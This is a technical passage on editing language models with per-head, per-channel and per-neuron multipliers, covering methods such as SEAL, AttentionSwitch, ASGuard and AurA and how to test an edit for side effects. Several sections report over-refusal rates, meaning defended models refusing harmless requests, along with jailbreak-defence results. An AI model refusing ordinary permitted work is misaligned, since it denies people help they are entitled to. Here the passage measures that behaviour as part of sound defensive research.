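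In models with grouped-query attention, heads that share values must also share R. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which R is a single positive number for each head or group. Even this simple rescaling affects rankings of heads by the size of their weight gradients. Doubling W_V and halving W_O leaves the model's outputs the same, but halves the gradient on W_V and doubles the one on W_O. The gradient on a multiplier does not change, because it is the product of an activation, which doubles, and that activation's gradient, which halves.

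Because of the symmetry, a head's function does not single out particular channels, but training still might. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines the same question in the residual stream. Its coordinates are arbitrary in theory, yet in large models a few of them reach values up to 20 times larger than any other.

They measured this with kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and should be 3 if features point in random directions. In a model with 200 million weights it was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the activations it was almost exactly 3. The heavy tails remained when the researchers trained a model whose normalisation step treats all directions alike, and rounding errors did not explain them either. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the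 step size for each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates used to store the weights. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, because a small model trained with plain gradient descent had no special coordinates in its residual stream.

Adam updates W_V and W_O in the same way, so it could give a head's channels some special meaning too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports privileged axes in the attention and feed-forward branches of transformers, though not in the residual stream. Another hint is that removing channel 94 of L1H18 brought most of the gain from removing that whole head. In arbitrary coordinates, a feature would spread over all 128 channels, and each would carry about 1/√128, or 9%, of its magnitude. But removing that channel probably gained only six questions out of 50, and Lee and colleagues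 picked the head because its removal helped most.

A direct test would apply a random R to each head, retrain the scaling vector and compare the results. If the edit worked equally well, the advantage of channel multipliers would come from having more of them, and the original channels would have no special role.

### Neurons have fixed coordinates

Feed-forward neurons don't have this problem, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated clockwise by 45°, it becomes (0, −1.41), which the function turns into (0, 0), and no later matrix can turn (0, 0) into (1, 0). *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (Mohan, 2026) shows that, for functions of this kind, reordering the coordinates and multiplying each by a positive number can be undone in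 the next layer. Those are exactly the changes that don't affect what a scaling vector can do.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the neurons between the two feed-forward matrices instead of the coordinates of the output after the second matrix. They suggest that the element-wise nonlinearity is the reason for this difference. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

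Per-channel multipliers are therefore better justified on neurons than on the outputs of heads. (IA)³ applies one of its three vectors to neurons, while SEAL and ASGuard apply all of theirs to head outputs.

### Retrieval with head scalars and channel multipliers

Lee and colleagues trained SEAL-H, which has one multiplier per head, and SEAL-C, which has one per channel, on the same 50 generated examples per task. The line retrieval results for the longest texts were as follows.

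| Model and text length | Unedited | SEAL-H | SEAL-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, 31,000 tokens | 32% | 80% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B, 31,000 tokens | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, 16,000 tokens | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| LongChat-13B, 16,000 tokens | 60% | 92% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B, 16,000 tokens | 42% | 94% | 94% |

SEAL-H averaged 90% and SEAL-C 95%, so head scalars provide most of the improvement. Across all six lengths and five models, SEAL-C was ahead in 8 comparisons and SEAL-H in 7, and they tied in the other 15. SEAL-H did better on LongChat-7B at every length up to 23,000 tokens. At 23,000 tokens, it scored 100% and SEAL-C scored 92%.

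Most of these gaps amount to a few questions, and the training settings matter as much as the choice between one multiplier per head and one per channel. In a separate set of runs on LongChat-7B with 50 examples, changing only the learning rate moved SEAL-H's score between 68% and 90% at 31,000 tokens. The highest score was above SEAL-C's 88%.

Channel multipliers outperform head multipliers much more clearly on RULER, a harder set of long-text tests. Lee and colleagues tested three models on three of its tasks, with 200 questions per task. SEAL-C scored higher in 37 of 42 comparisons, SEAL-H scored higher in three, and two were tied. The gaps were widest on common word extraction, where the model must list the most frequent words.

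| Model and text length | Unedited | SEAL-H | SEAL-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, 32,000 tokens | 37.7 | 76.5 | 93.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 28.5 | 66.4 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 tokens | 2.6 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 64,000 tokens | 0.3 | 59.8 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64,000 tokens | 0.1 | 21.8 | 95.7 |

The training texts for Llama were between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens long. SEAL-C still worked on texts four times as long as the longest of these, while SEAL-H mostly failed. If SEAL-C's extra multipliers had merely overfitted to the training examples, it would more likely have done worse than SEAL-H at that length.

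SEAL-C also transferred better than SEAL-H between RULER tasks. On questions about real documents, SEAL-C raised LongChat-7B's average from 23.3 to 31.3 when the answer required several documents, while SEAL-H raised it to 26.1. The gains were smaller when the answer was in a single document, from 31.9 to 35.5 with SEAL-C and to 33.3 with SEAL-H.

### The same comparison in a jailbreak defence

Obidov and colleagues replaced AttentionSwitch's single factor per head with a separate factor for each channel and trained both versions on 30 examples. Averaged over five models, the results were:

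| | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per head | 96.57% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| One factor per channel | 96.21% | 95.88% | 12.72% |

Using one multiplier per channel instead of one per head did not stop more attacks, but it made the models refuse more harmless requests. Both the share of harmless prompts answered and the over-refusal rate got worse in all five models. The difference was largest in Gemma-3-27B, where the share answered fell from 99.2% to 95.6% and over-refusal rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. For most of the other models the difference is within sampling error, so the evidence comes mainly from the average and the consistent direction. The evidence is stronger for ordinary harmless prompts than for over-refusal.

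Obidov and colleagues favour head scalars because they preserve the relative sizes of a head's channels. Overfitting would produce the same result, since 15 harmless examples provide little information for setting thousands of separate factors. Repeating the comparison with their larger set of 120 examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Activation scalars against steering vectors

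The experiments by Stoehr and colleagues are often relevant to this choice, but they compare multiplying by a scalar with adding a vector, so the edits differ in form as well as in number of learned parameters. They trained both kinds of edit with the same objective, but the steering vectors had far more learned parameters (1,459,200 against 912 in the GPT2-XL example).

Steering vectors were generally more effective on the training prompts but lost much of this advantage on the test prompts, which Stoehr and colleagues attribute to overfitting. When they fitted the vectors to the same prompt five times, the directions differed each time, so the data evidently did not determine them. The changes in length were more stable.

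However, more overfitting did not always worsen results. In one experiment, GPT2-Small read a false statement about a country's capital and then had to choose between the true and the false answer. The figures measure how far each edit fell short of controlling that choice, so zero is best.

| Edit | Training prompts | Test prompts | Differently worded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed activation scalars | 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
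| Steering vectors | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.16 |
| Input-dependent scalars | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

The steering vectors did much worse on differently worded prompts but still beat the fixed scalars, which had not fitted even the training prompts well. These results come from a small model and one setting of the training options. They suggest that a very small edit can fail because it is too rigid, and that letting the scalar depend on the input makes the edit much less rigid.

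### Fixed and input-dependent multipliers

Stoehr and colleagues made their scalars input-dependent by computing each one from the activation it multiplies. AttentionSwitch computes its factor from the head's query instead:

α = exp[λ tanh(q · w / √d + b)]

Here q is the query at the current token, rescaled so that its entries have a typical size of 1, and d is the number of entries. The editor learns w and b for each head. Dividing by √d keeps the sum at a similar scale for heads of different sizes.

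The output of tanh is always between −1 and 1, so with λ = log 5, the value Obidov and colleagues use, α lies between 1/5 and 5. If the expression inside tanh is 0, α is 1 and the head is unchanged. At 0.5, α is about 2.1, and at −0.5 it is the reciprocal, about 0.48. Because α cannot fall below 1/5, it can weaken a head but cannot remove or reverse it. Rotating the query coordinates would not limit this edit, because rotating w in the same way gives the same α.

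Obidov and colleagues also trained fixed factors to measure how much it helps to make the factors depend on the input. For both fixed and input-dependent factors, they chose the heads and the scale jointly.

| Attacks rejected | Unedited | Fixed factors | Input-dependent factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5% | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.8% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.8% | 90.1% | 99.8% |
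| DeepSeek-7B | 61.7% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 43.2% | 56.3% | 91.6% |
| Average | 71.2% | 82.87% | 96.58% |

The models that were weakest before the edit gained most from input-dependent factors. Fixed factors worked nearly as well on Llama, but on OpenChat they achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that input-dependent factors did. The models answered about as many ordinary harmless prompts with input-dependent factors (97.7%) as with fixed ones (97.6%), and over-refusal was slightly lower with input-dependent factors (10.1% against 11.4%).

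If a head is useful on harmless text, a fixed multiplier has to be a compromise between the harmful and harmless examples. A multiplier that depends on the input can stay near 1 on harmless examples and move away from 1 on harmful ones.

A fixed scaling vector needs 128 numbers per head, and an input-dependent scalar needs 129. Someone editing a model with a limited number of training examples can therefore use roughly the same number of values either to change the direction of a head's output or to decide when to change its length. For jailbreaks, the input-dependent scalar gave better results, though only fixed multipliers can be merged into the weights.

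### When channel multipliers are worth it

Head scalars are a sensible starting point because they are quick to train and do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Channel multipliers are worth trying if head scalars fall well short of the behaviour the editor needs, as they did on common word extraction. Head scalars are more likely to fall short if ablation shows that one head contains both helpful and harmful channels. In AttentionSwitch, head scalars stopped nearly all the attacks, which left little for channel multipliers to improve.

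Before choosing one multiplier per channel, the editor should compare it with one per head on harmless prompts as well as on the target. Lee and colleagues' retrieval tests could not have revealed the kind of harm that Obidov and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues also measured LongChat-7B on MMLU, where it scored 42.5 unedited, 42.3 with per-head scaling (SEAL-H) and 42.2 with per-channel scaling (SEAL-C), but a multiple-choice test does not show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

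The least evidence is available for fixed multipliers in a chat model. Obidov and colleagues compared scalars with vectors only for multipliers that depend on the input. ASGuard uses fixed vectors, but it also chooses its heads differently and fine-tunes the weights afterwards, so its results can't isolate the effect of one multiplier per channel.

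## Fitting the multipliers

After choosing the heads and the form of the scale, an editor usually fits the multipliers by gradient descent, the method also used to train a model's weights.

1. Set every multiplier to 1, so that the edited model starts out identical to the original.
2. Freeze the weights.
3. Run the model, with the scaling active, on some training examples, each of which has a prompt and a desired answer.
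4. Compute the loss, a number that falls as the desired answer becomes more probable.
5. Compute how the loss depends on each multiplier, and move each one a small step in the direction that lowers it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of passes over the examples.

The usual loss is the average negative log probability of the T tokens in the desired answer y, given the prompt x:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

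A token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1.

Freezing the weights saves more memory than computation. The optimiser stores state for perhaps a thousand multipliers instead of eight billion weights, but the gradients still have to pass back through every layer above the lowest scaled head.

### The gradient for one channel

Let hₜ be a channel's activation at position t, s its multiplier and h′ₜ = s·hₜ the scaled output. The activation hₜ does not depend on s, because the head's inputs all come from earlier layers. The multiplier therefore affects the loss only through the scaled outputs, and the chain rule gives

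∂L/∂s = Σₜ (∂L/∂h′ₜ)(∂h′ₜ/∂s) = Σₜ gₜhₜ

where gₜ = ∂L/∂h′ₜ is the loss gradient at the scaled output. Take a text with three positions.

| Position | Activation h | Loss gradient g | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the multiplier s is the sum of the products, 0.10. Because the gradient is positive, a step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 lowers s from 1 to 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995. The gradient also gives a rough estimate of the effect of ablation. If the loss were linear in s, removing the channel (s = 0) would lower the loss by 0.10.

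The gradient for a head scalar also sums over the head's channels. If one channel has a gradient of 0.10 and another −0.10, they cancel and the head scalar doesn't change, whereas two separate multipliers would move in opposite directions. A single factor can therefore fail when a head contains both helpful and harmful channels.

SEAL and AttentionSwitch both use AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and updates

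s ← s − η · m/√v

where η is the learning rate. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) After Adam's correction for starting both averages at zero, the first step has m = 0.10 and √v = 0.10. Their ratio is 1, so the multiplier moves by the full learning rate, from 1 to 0.95. If the gradient had been a thousand times smaller, the first step would have been practically the same. Later steps get shorter if the gradient keeps changing sign.

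Under Adam, the learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far a multiplier can move from 1. A channel that barely affects the target behaviour can move as far as one that affects it strongly, if its small gradient keeps the same sign. Such a channel may be important for something else.

AdamW's weight decay pulls every learned number slightly towards zero. If that number is the multiplier s itself, decay pulls the channel towards ablation. Learning α in 1 + α, or a number inside an exponential as in AttentionSwitch, is a better default because decay then pulls the multiplier towards 1, which leaves the channel unchanged. The effect is small in short fits. With a learning rate and weight decay of 0.01 each, 50 steps of decay shrink the learned number by about 0.5%.

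### Training objectives

The main methods differ in whether their loss covers inputs unrelated to the target behaviour. ASGuard's does not. Park and colleagues pair harmful prompts x with predefined refusals y_safe and minimise

L(s) = −E[log P(y_safe | x; s)]

where E is the average over the pairs. A model that refused every request, including one for a recipe, would do as well on this loss as a model that refused only the harmful ones. The small number of heads and the short training limit how far the edit can go in that direction, but no example pulls it back. This may be why over-refusal more than doubled when they scaled the chosen heads in Llama.

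SEAL also trains without unrelated examples. Lee and colleagues generate random content in the format of the task. For line retrieval, they train the model to answer in a fixed sentence that ends with the right number. Because the number differs each time, the model can't reach a low loss by repeating one stock answer, as it could with a refusal objective. However, the objective still doesn't protect the model's other abilities.

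Part of what SEAL learns could be the answer format. To test this, Lee and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, without any scaling. At about 30,000 tokens, this raised LongChat-7B's accuracy from 32% to 50%, far less than either form of SEAL did, so the format explains at most part of the gain. The learned scales are still fairly specific to the task. Those trained on one word-counting task helped with another, but not much with tracking variables.

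For AttentionSwitch, by contrast, Obidov and colleagues train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. For the harmful ones, the desired answer is a refusal in the model's own style, and for the harmless ones it is what the unedited model answered. If that answer is a random sample from the original model's distribution p₀, and p_s is the edited model's distribution, the expected loss on a harmless prompt, summed over the answer's tokens, is

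−E[log p_s(y | x)] = H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p_s)

The entropy H(p₀) does not depend on the edit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, so the loss on the harmless half of the data penalises any departure from the original model's behaviour. With one answer per prompt, the estimate is noisy. If the answers are the most likely ones instead of random samples, the loss also pushes the model to become more confident in them.

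This protects only the kinds of prompt in the data. The harmless examples are ordinary instructions, without the alarming words that provoke over-refusal. Average over-refusal across the five models rose from 8.6% before the edit to 10.1% after training on 30 examples and 13.0% after training on 120, although half of the added examples were harmless. An obvious remedy to try is adding harmless prompts that look harmful.

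Stoehr and colleagues write their requirements for a good edit directly into the objective. They train the activation scalars α so that a strength of β = 1 makes the model choose the correct answer and β = −1 the wrong one. Let c and w be the model's scores for the correct and wrong answers before the softmax, let p be the original distribution over the next token, and let the signs + and − mark the model edited with β = 1 and β = −1. The three terms are

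effectiveness: E = −(1/N) Σ [max(0, w⁺ − c⁺ + m) + max(0, c⁻ − w⁻ + m)]

faithfulness: F = −(1/N) Σ [KL(p⁺ ‖ p) + KL(p⁻ ‖ p)]

minimality: M = −Σ |α|

where the first two sums run over the N training prompts and the third over all the scalars. Training maximises E + λ_F F + λ_M M.

The first term is zero once the preferred answer leads by at least the margin m in both directions. With a margin of 1, there is no penalty at β = 1 if the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one 3. At β = −1, where the wrong answer is preferred, the penalty is 1.5 if the correct answer still leads by 0.5. The second term penalises changes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It partly conflicts with the first, since flipping the answer also changes these probabilities. The third term pulls every α towards zero with the same force however small it already is, so scalars that contribute little end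 up making little or no change.

This KL penalty runs in the opposite direction from AttentionSwitch's. It is KL(p_s ‖ p₀), where p_s is the edited model's distribution and p₀ the original's, while AttentionSwitch uses KL(p₀ ‖ p_s). Suppose the original model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, and the edited model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then KL(p₀ ‖ p_s) is 1.61, but KL(p_s ‖ p₀) is only 0.64, and would rise to just 0.69 if the second continuation's probability fell to zero. AttentionSwitch's version therefore penalises the edited model more for losing continuations that the original would have written, which is the more relevant kind of harm for general capability.

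A more serious limit is that Stoehr and colleagues compute the penalty only on the task's own prompts. An edit can leave the model's predictions for all other words unchanged on questions about capital cities and still disturb its predictions on program code. Even on similar test prompts, edits that were highly effective on the training prompts tended to be less faithful. But the penalty needs no desired answers, so an editor could easily compute it on unlabelled text from many subjects as well.

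### Data and settings

All these fits use little data. The settings for the scaling stage are as follows.

| Method | Training examples | Harmless or unrelated | Learning rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 50 | none | mostly 0.01 (range 0.005 to 0.05) | 1 |
| AttentionSwitch | 30 or 120 | half | 0.002 for the factors, 0.02 for selection | 28 |
| ASGuard on Llama, Qwen and OLMo | rewordings of 100 requests | none | 0.05 | 3 |
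| ASGuard on Gemma | rewordings of 100 requests | none | 0.07 | 5 |

Training SEAL for a 7-billion-weight model on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, took about 10 minutes with texts of 16,000 tokens and about 40 minutes with texts of 31,000. Training time roughly quadruples when text length doubles because each token attends to all earlier ones.

Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and numbers of examples for SEAL-H on LongChat-7B. Each run made one pass over the data, so more examples also meant more training steps. The learning rate multiplied by the number of examples measures how far the multipliers could have moved, and it predicts accuracy at 31,000 tokens quite well.

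| Rate × examples | Settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 × 10 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 × 30 and 0.03 × 10 | 74% and 76% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.02 × 30 and 0.01 × 70 | 82% and 82% |
| 1.0 | 0.01 × 99 and 0.02 × 50 | 82% and 82% |
| 2.0 to 2.1 | 0.02 × 99 and 0.03 × 70 | 70% and 86% |

Much of the apparent benefit of more data in this experiment may come from more training steps. Training on 25 examples for two passes, which keeps the number of steps the same, worked about as well as training on 50 examples for one pass. Ten examples for five passes did worse, though still far better than no edit. The results become erratic at the largest distances, so pushing the multipliers further is risky even for the target behaviour.

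AttentionSwitch needs somewhat more data than its training sets contain, because Obidov and colleagues also tuned the settings on a validation set of 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, twice the size of the smaller training set. The harmful training prompts are split equally between plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and requests with an optimised string of characters. The other six types of attack appear only in the test.

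For ASGuard, Park and colleagues drew both the training and test prompts from past-tense rewordings of the same 100 requests. The drop in attack success therefore mainly shows that the edit works on new wordings of familiar requests, and the drop may be smaller for new requests. They also tested other types of attack on Llama, which is a better check of how far the defence extends, but they ran those tests on the model after fine-tuning.

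Gemma needed the strongest fit of the four models, with a higher learning rate and more passes. Scaling also lowered its MMLU score the most. The larger drop may be connected to the stronger fit, which moves the multipliers further, but the comparison changes both the model and the fitting settings. Fitting Gemma at several strengths and measuring MMLU each time would separate the effect of the settings from that of the model.

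ASGuard uses stronger vectors for fine-tuning than for its scaling-only results. Park and colleagues train the stronger vectors with learning rates of 0.09 or 0.1 for seven to nine passes. Anyone reproducing the method has to fit the multipliers separately for each purpose.

The settings also matter for comparing ASGuard with AttentionSwitch. When Obidov and colleagues reran ASGuard, they trained its multipliers with a learning rate of 0.001 for three passes over the data and called this consistent with the original implementation. ASGuard's appendix gives learning rates 50 to 70 times higher. With 30 examples, three passes are at most 90 steps, so under Adam a multiplier could move only about 0.09 from 1. At the published learning rate for Llama, it could move that far in two steps.

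The rerun's results partly fit this explanation. ASGuard raised the share of rejected attacks by only about half a point on DeepSeek-7B and Vicuna-13B, but by 32 points on OpenChat-3.5-7B. A larger rate might have done worse on the validation set. Still, the comparison probably understates both ASGuard's protection against attacks and its side effects, because a multiplier that has hardly moved can have little effect, good or bad.

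None of these papers describes stopping a fit when an unrelated ability starts to decline. Each fit runs for a preset number of passes, so anyone who wants to protect such an ability has to measure it separately.

### Damping neurons that detect toxic text

Some methods compute multipliers from a formula instead of training them. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduced AurA, an early example for language models. AurA reduces toxic language by weakening each neuron in proportion to how well it distinguishes toxic sentences from others.

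Suau and colleagues ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and recorded every neuron's highest activation in each. They then computed the neuron's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment activates it more than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The multiplier is

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) if AUROC > 0.5, otherwise 1

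Suppose a neuron's highest activations are 3 and 5 on two toxic comments and 1, 2 and 4 on three non-toxic comments. The toxic comment has the higher value in five of the six pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment, so the AUROC is 0.83 and the multiplier is 0.33. A neuron with an AUROC of 1 gets a multiplier of 0.

The formula has no learning rate or other setting to tune, and the factors can go straight into the weights and biases. With samples of this size, about half of the neurons that carry no information about toxicity will score slightly above 0.5 by chance, but the formula weakens them by only about 2% on average.

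Suau and colleagues measured the effect on general capability with a set of common-sense reasoning tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better prediction.

| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 29.07 → 28.11 | 0.389 → 0.389 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 9.00 → 9.52 | 0.504 → 0.480 |
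| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 7.39 → 7.63 | 0.571 → 0.569 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 5.98 → 6.32 | 0.479 → 0.466 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 → 0.240 | 5.72 → 5.98 | 0.552 → 0.542 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 5.98 → 7.96 | 0.531 → 0.529 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 6.24 → 6.96 | 0.572 → 0.572 |

Toxicity fell by a quarter to a half. The common-sense scores changed little, with the largest drop on Falcon-7B. But on Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose by a third while the common-sense score hardly changed. An edit can therefore appear damaging on one measure but not the other, and someone who checked only the common-sense scores would have missed most of the change.

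Suau and colleagues also tried simpler edits. Halving the activations of a chosen number of the best detectors worked well on MPT-7B. Setting them to zero worked for a small number, but beyond about 2,000 neurons both perplexity and toxicity rose. On Mistral-7B, however, zeroing gave lower toxicity (0.103) and perplexity (6.78) than AurA. The drawback of zeroing is that the right number of neurons differs from model to model.

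Weakening random neurons raised perplexity but barely changed toxicity. The factor was computed rather than trained, so it could not adapt to the goal as the multipliers that Park and colleagues trained on random heads could. This makes the control better evidence that the selected neurons contribute to the behaviour.

AurA's weakness is that it scales each neuron based only on how well that neuron detects toxicity. A neuron that responds to insults may also respond to anger in a novel, and the formula still weakens it. The formula also doesn't account for how neurons affect one another through later layers.

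### Scale-and-shift maps

A more flexible formula gives each neuron a multiplier ω and a shift b, so that an activation z becomes ωz + b. Linear-AcT, the method in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), fits ω and b so that a neuron's transformed activations on one set of texts, such as toxic sentences, match the distribution of its original activations on another set.

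For each neuron, the method sorts both sets of activations and fits a straight line from one to the other. If a neuron's values are 1, 3 and 5 on toxic sentences and 2, 3 and 4 on harmless ones, the best line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1.5, which maps 1, 3 and 5 to exactly 2, 3 and 4. The standard least-squares formula gives the slope and intercept without gradient descent. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the change to apply.

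Like a steering vector, the shift can activate an inactive neuron. In this example, it changes an activation of zero to 1.5. The method also treats neurons as independent, a simplification acknowledged in its paper. The method depends on how well the sample sentences represent the two kinds of text.

Fitting each layer separately causes a further problem, because a change in one layer alters the inputs of the next. If every layer's map is fitted to the unedited model, later maps may correct a difference that earlier ones have already removed. Linear-AcT can reduce this problem by fitting the layers in order and recomputing the activations each time. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces LinEAS, which trains the maps of all layers together. LinEAS keeps the scale-and-shift form but returns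 to gradient descent.

LinEAS sorts each neuron's activations in the edited model on toxic sentences and in the original model on non-toxic ones. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sorted lists, over all neurons and layers. An optional penalty on |ω − 1| and |b| keeps most neurons unedited. After each step, the penalty moves every ω towards 1 by a fixed amount, without going past 1. If that amount is 0.05, a multiplier of 1.20 becomes 1.15 and one of 1.03 becomes exactly 1. With this penalty, LinEAS selects neurons and fits their multipliers at the same time, as AttentionSwitch does, but without a fixed budget.

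Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS for 1,000 steps on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, and left out the sparsity penalty in their main comparison. This cut toxicity on Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 5.5. To check general ability, they measured the model's MMLU score and its perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. Two rival methods, one that adds steering vectors and one that trains small edits to the residual stream, harmed these results more than LinEAS did. They discounted the low toxicity of those two methods because a model that can no longer write properly, and produces random sentences, also scores low on toxicity.

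LinEAS has the same gap as ASGuard. It uses non-toxic sentences only as a target and runs them through the original model, so the loss never measures what the maps do to non-toxic text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds an input-dependent strength to LinEAS, which would allow the model to leave harmless text alone. When trained on the original loss, the strength came out close to its full value for every input, because nothing in the loss favoured a lower one. The paper therefore adds a second term that penalises any difference between each activation on the target texts and its original value. An input-dependent multiplier can leave unrelated text alone only if the training data and the loss include such text.

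## Testing whether general capability survived

To measure how much a scaling edit has harmed general capability, an editor runs the original and edited models on the same tests, most of them unrelated to the target behaviour. The main studies of scaling use MMLU and, for jailbreak defences, a few tests of refusal. MMLU would detect a large loss of knowledge, but a model can keep its MMLU score while writing worse long answers or refusing to help. Many of these tests are also too small to detect a loss of two or three points.

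A fuller procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose tests unlike the training data, and fix the largest acceptable loss on each.
2. Run the original model twice, to see how much its scores vary without any edit.
3. Run the edited model with the same software, prompts and settings, and save every answer.
4. Compare the two models question by question, and compute a confidence interval for each loss.
5. Measure how far the edited model's predictions diverge from the original's on ordinary text.
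6. Repeat the tests with random heads, with several strengths of the edit and with several training seeds.
7. Accept the edit only if every interval stays below the limit from step 1.

### What MMLU measures

In most MMLU runs, the harness (the software that gives the model the questions and marks the results) compares the scores the model gives the four options as the next token, rather than having the model write an answer. The question counts as right if the correct option has the highest score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this method for all the multiple-choice tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*

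If an edited model gives 90% probability to a word that opens a refusal, 5% to the correct letter and less to each of the other letters, the question counts as right, even though a user would have received a refusal. Something similar happened when Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of 30% refusals and 70% ordinary chat. The model then refused 98.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, but its MMLU score fell only from 74.2 to 74.1.

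MMLU is also a poor test of long answers because it scores only one token per question. A fixed scaling vector acts on every token the model writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up over several paragraphs.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering made jailbreaks more successful, a side effect that MMLU did not detect. Scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, mostly changed by less than 5 points, though two of the reported changes were 8.5 and 12.3. The paper reasonably argues from the steady scores that a general decline in capability did not cause the extra jailbreaks, but the same scores would be poor evidence that steering had no side effects.

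In other cases MMLU is the most sensitive test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered MMLU by 16 points, a sharper fall than on two tests of open-ended answers. The method also changed neutral text that needed no correction. MMLU is therefore worth keeping alongside other tests.

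### Tests to add

Yang and colleagues built the broadest set of side-effect tests so far, SteerScope, and applied it to 23 ways of changing the behaviour of two Gemma-2 models. Its 11 measures cover knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, fluency, relevance, social bias, truthfulness, jailbreaks and false refusals. The tests can be used on any edit, but most of the activation edits compared add to the activations instead of multiplying them, so the ranking of methods may not apply to scaling.

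False refusal needs its own test, because an edit that does well on knowledge and fluency may still make the model refuse harmless requests. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods by the damage they did on each measure. For the larger model, the rankings mostly agreed, but the ranking for false refusal correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the prompts must also be able to reveal the side effect. To test for over-refusal, Obidov and colleagues used 250 harmless requests from XSTest that contain alarming words.

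Tests in other languages can reveal damage that English tests understate. One method in SteerScope, HyperSteer, had almost the same effect on the target in English as in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish (0.79 and 0.80 on a two-point scale). But it reduced fluency by 0.16 points in English and 0.45 in the other languages, and relevance by 0.34 and 0.72. For 11 of the 13 methods in this comparison, relevance fell more in the other languages.

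For mathematics and code, the model should write out its full answer, so that the harness can check the mathematics against the known result and the code by running it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests an activation edit on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 541 tests of instruction following, 1,400 questions from a harder version of MMLU and 171 questions on emotional intelligence. Neither this set nor SteerScope includes code, so anyone testing an edit would have to add it.

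Long answers usually need another model to judge them. SteerScope takes its judging prompts from an earlier benchmark, AxBench, in which the judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings. People's ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but both correlations are only moderate. It may be easier to show the judge an answer from the original model and one from the edited model, in random order, and ask which is better. The edit has done harm if the edited model wins clearly less than half the time. Refusals are easier to judge than quality. Obidov and colleagues' judge agreed with a human annotator on 525 of 540 examples.

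### Divergence on ordinary text

Every test covers only the abilities that somebody thought to include. A broader check is to run both models over the same ordinary text and compare their predictions at each position:

D = (1/T) Σₜ KL(p₀(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ p_s(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here x is a text of T tokens, and p₀ and p_s are again the original and edited models' next-token distributions. Any text can be used, including program code, conversations and other languages, because computing D does not require correct answers.

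Perplexity is easier to compute but can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.4 to each of two words that come next, and the edited model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The perplexity is 2.5 for both models even though both predictions have changed a lot, whereas D would be positive at both positions.

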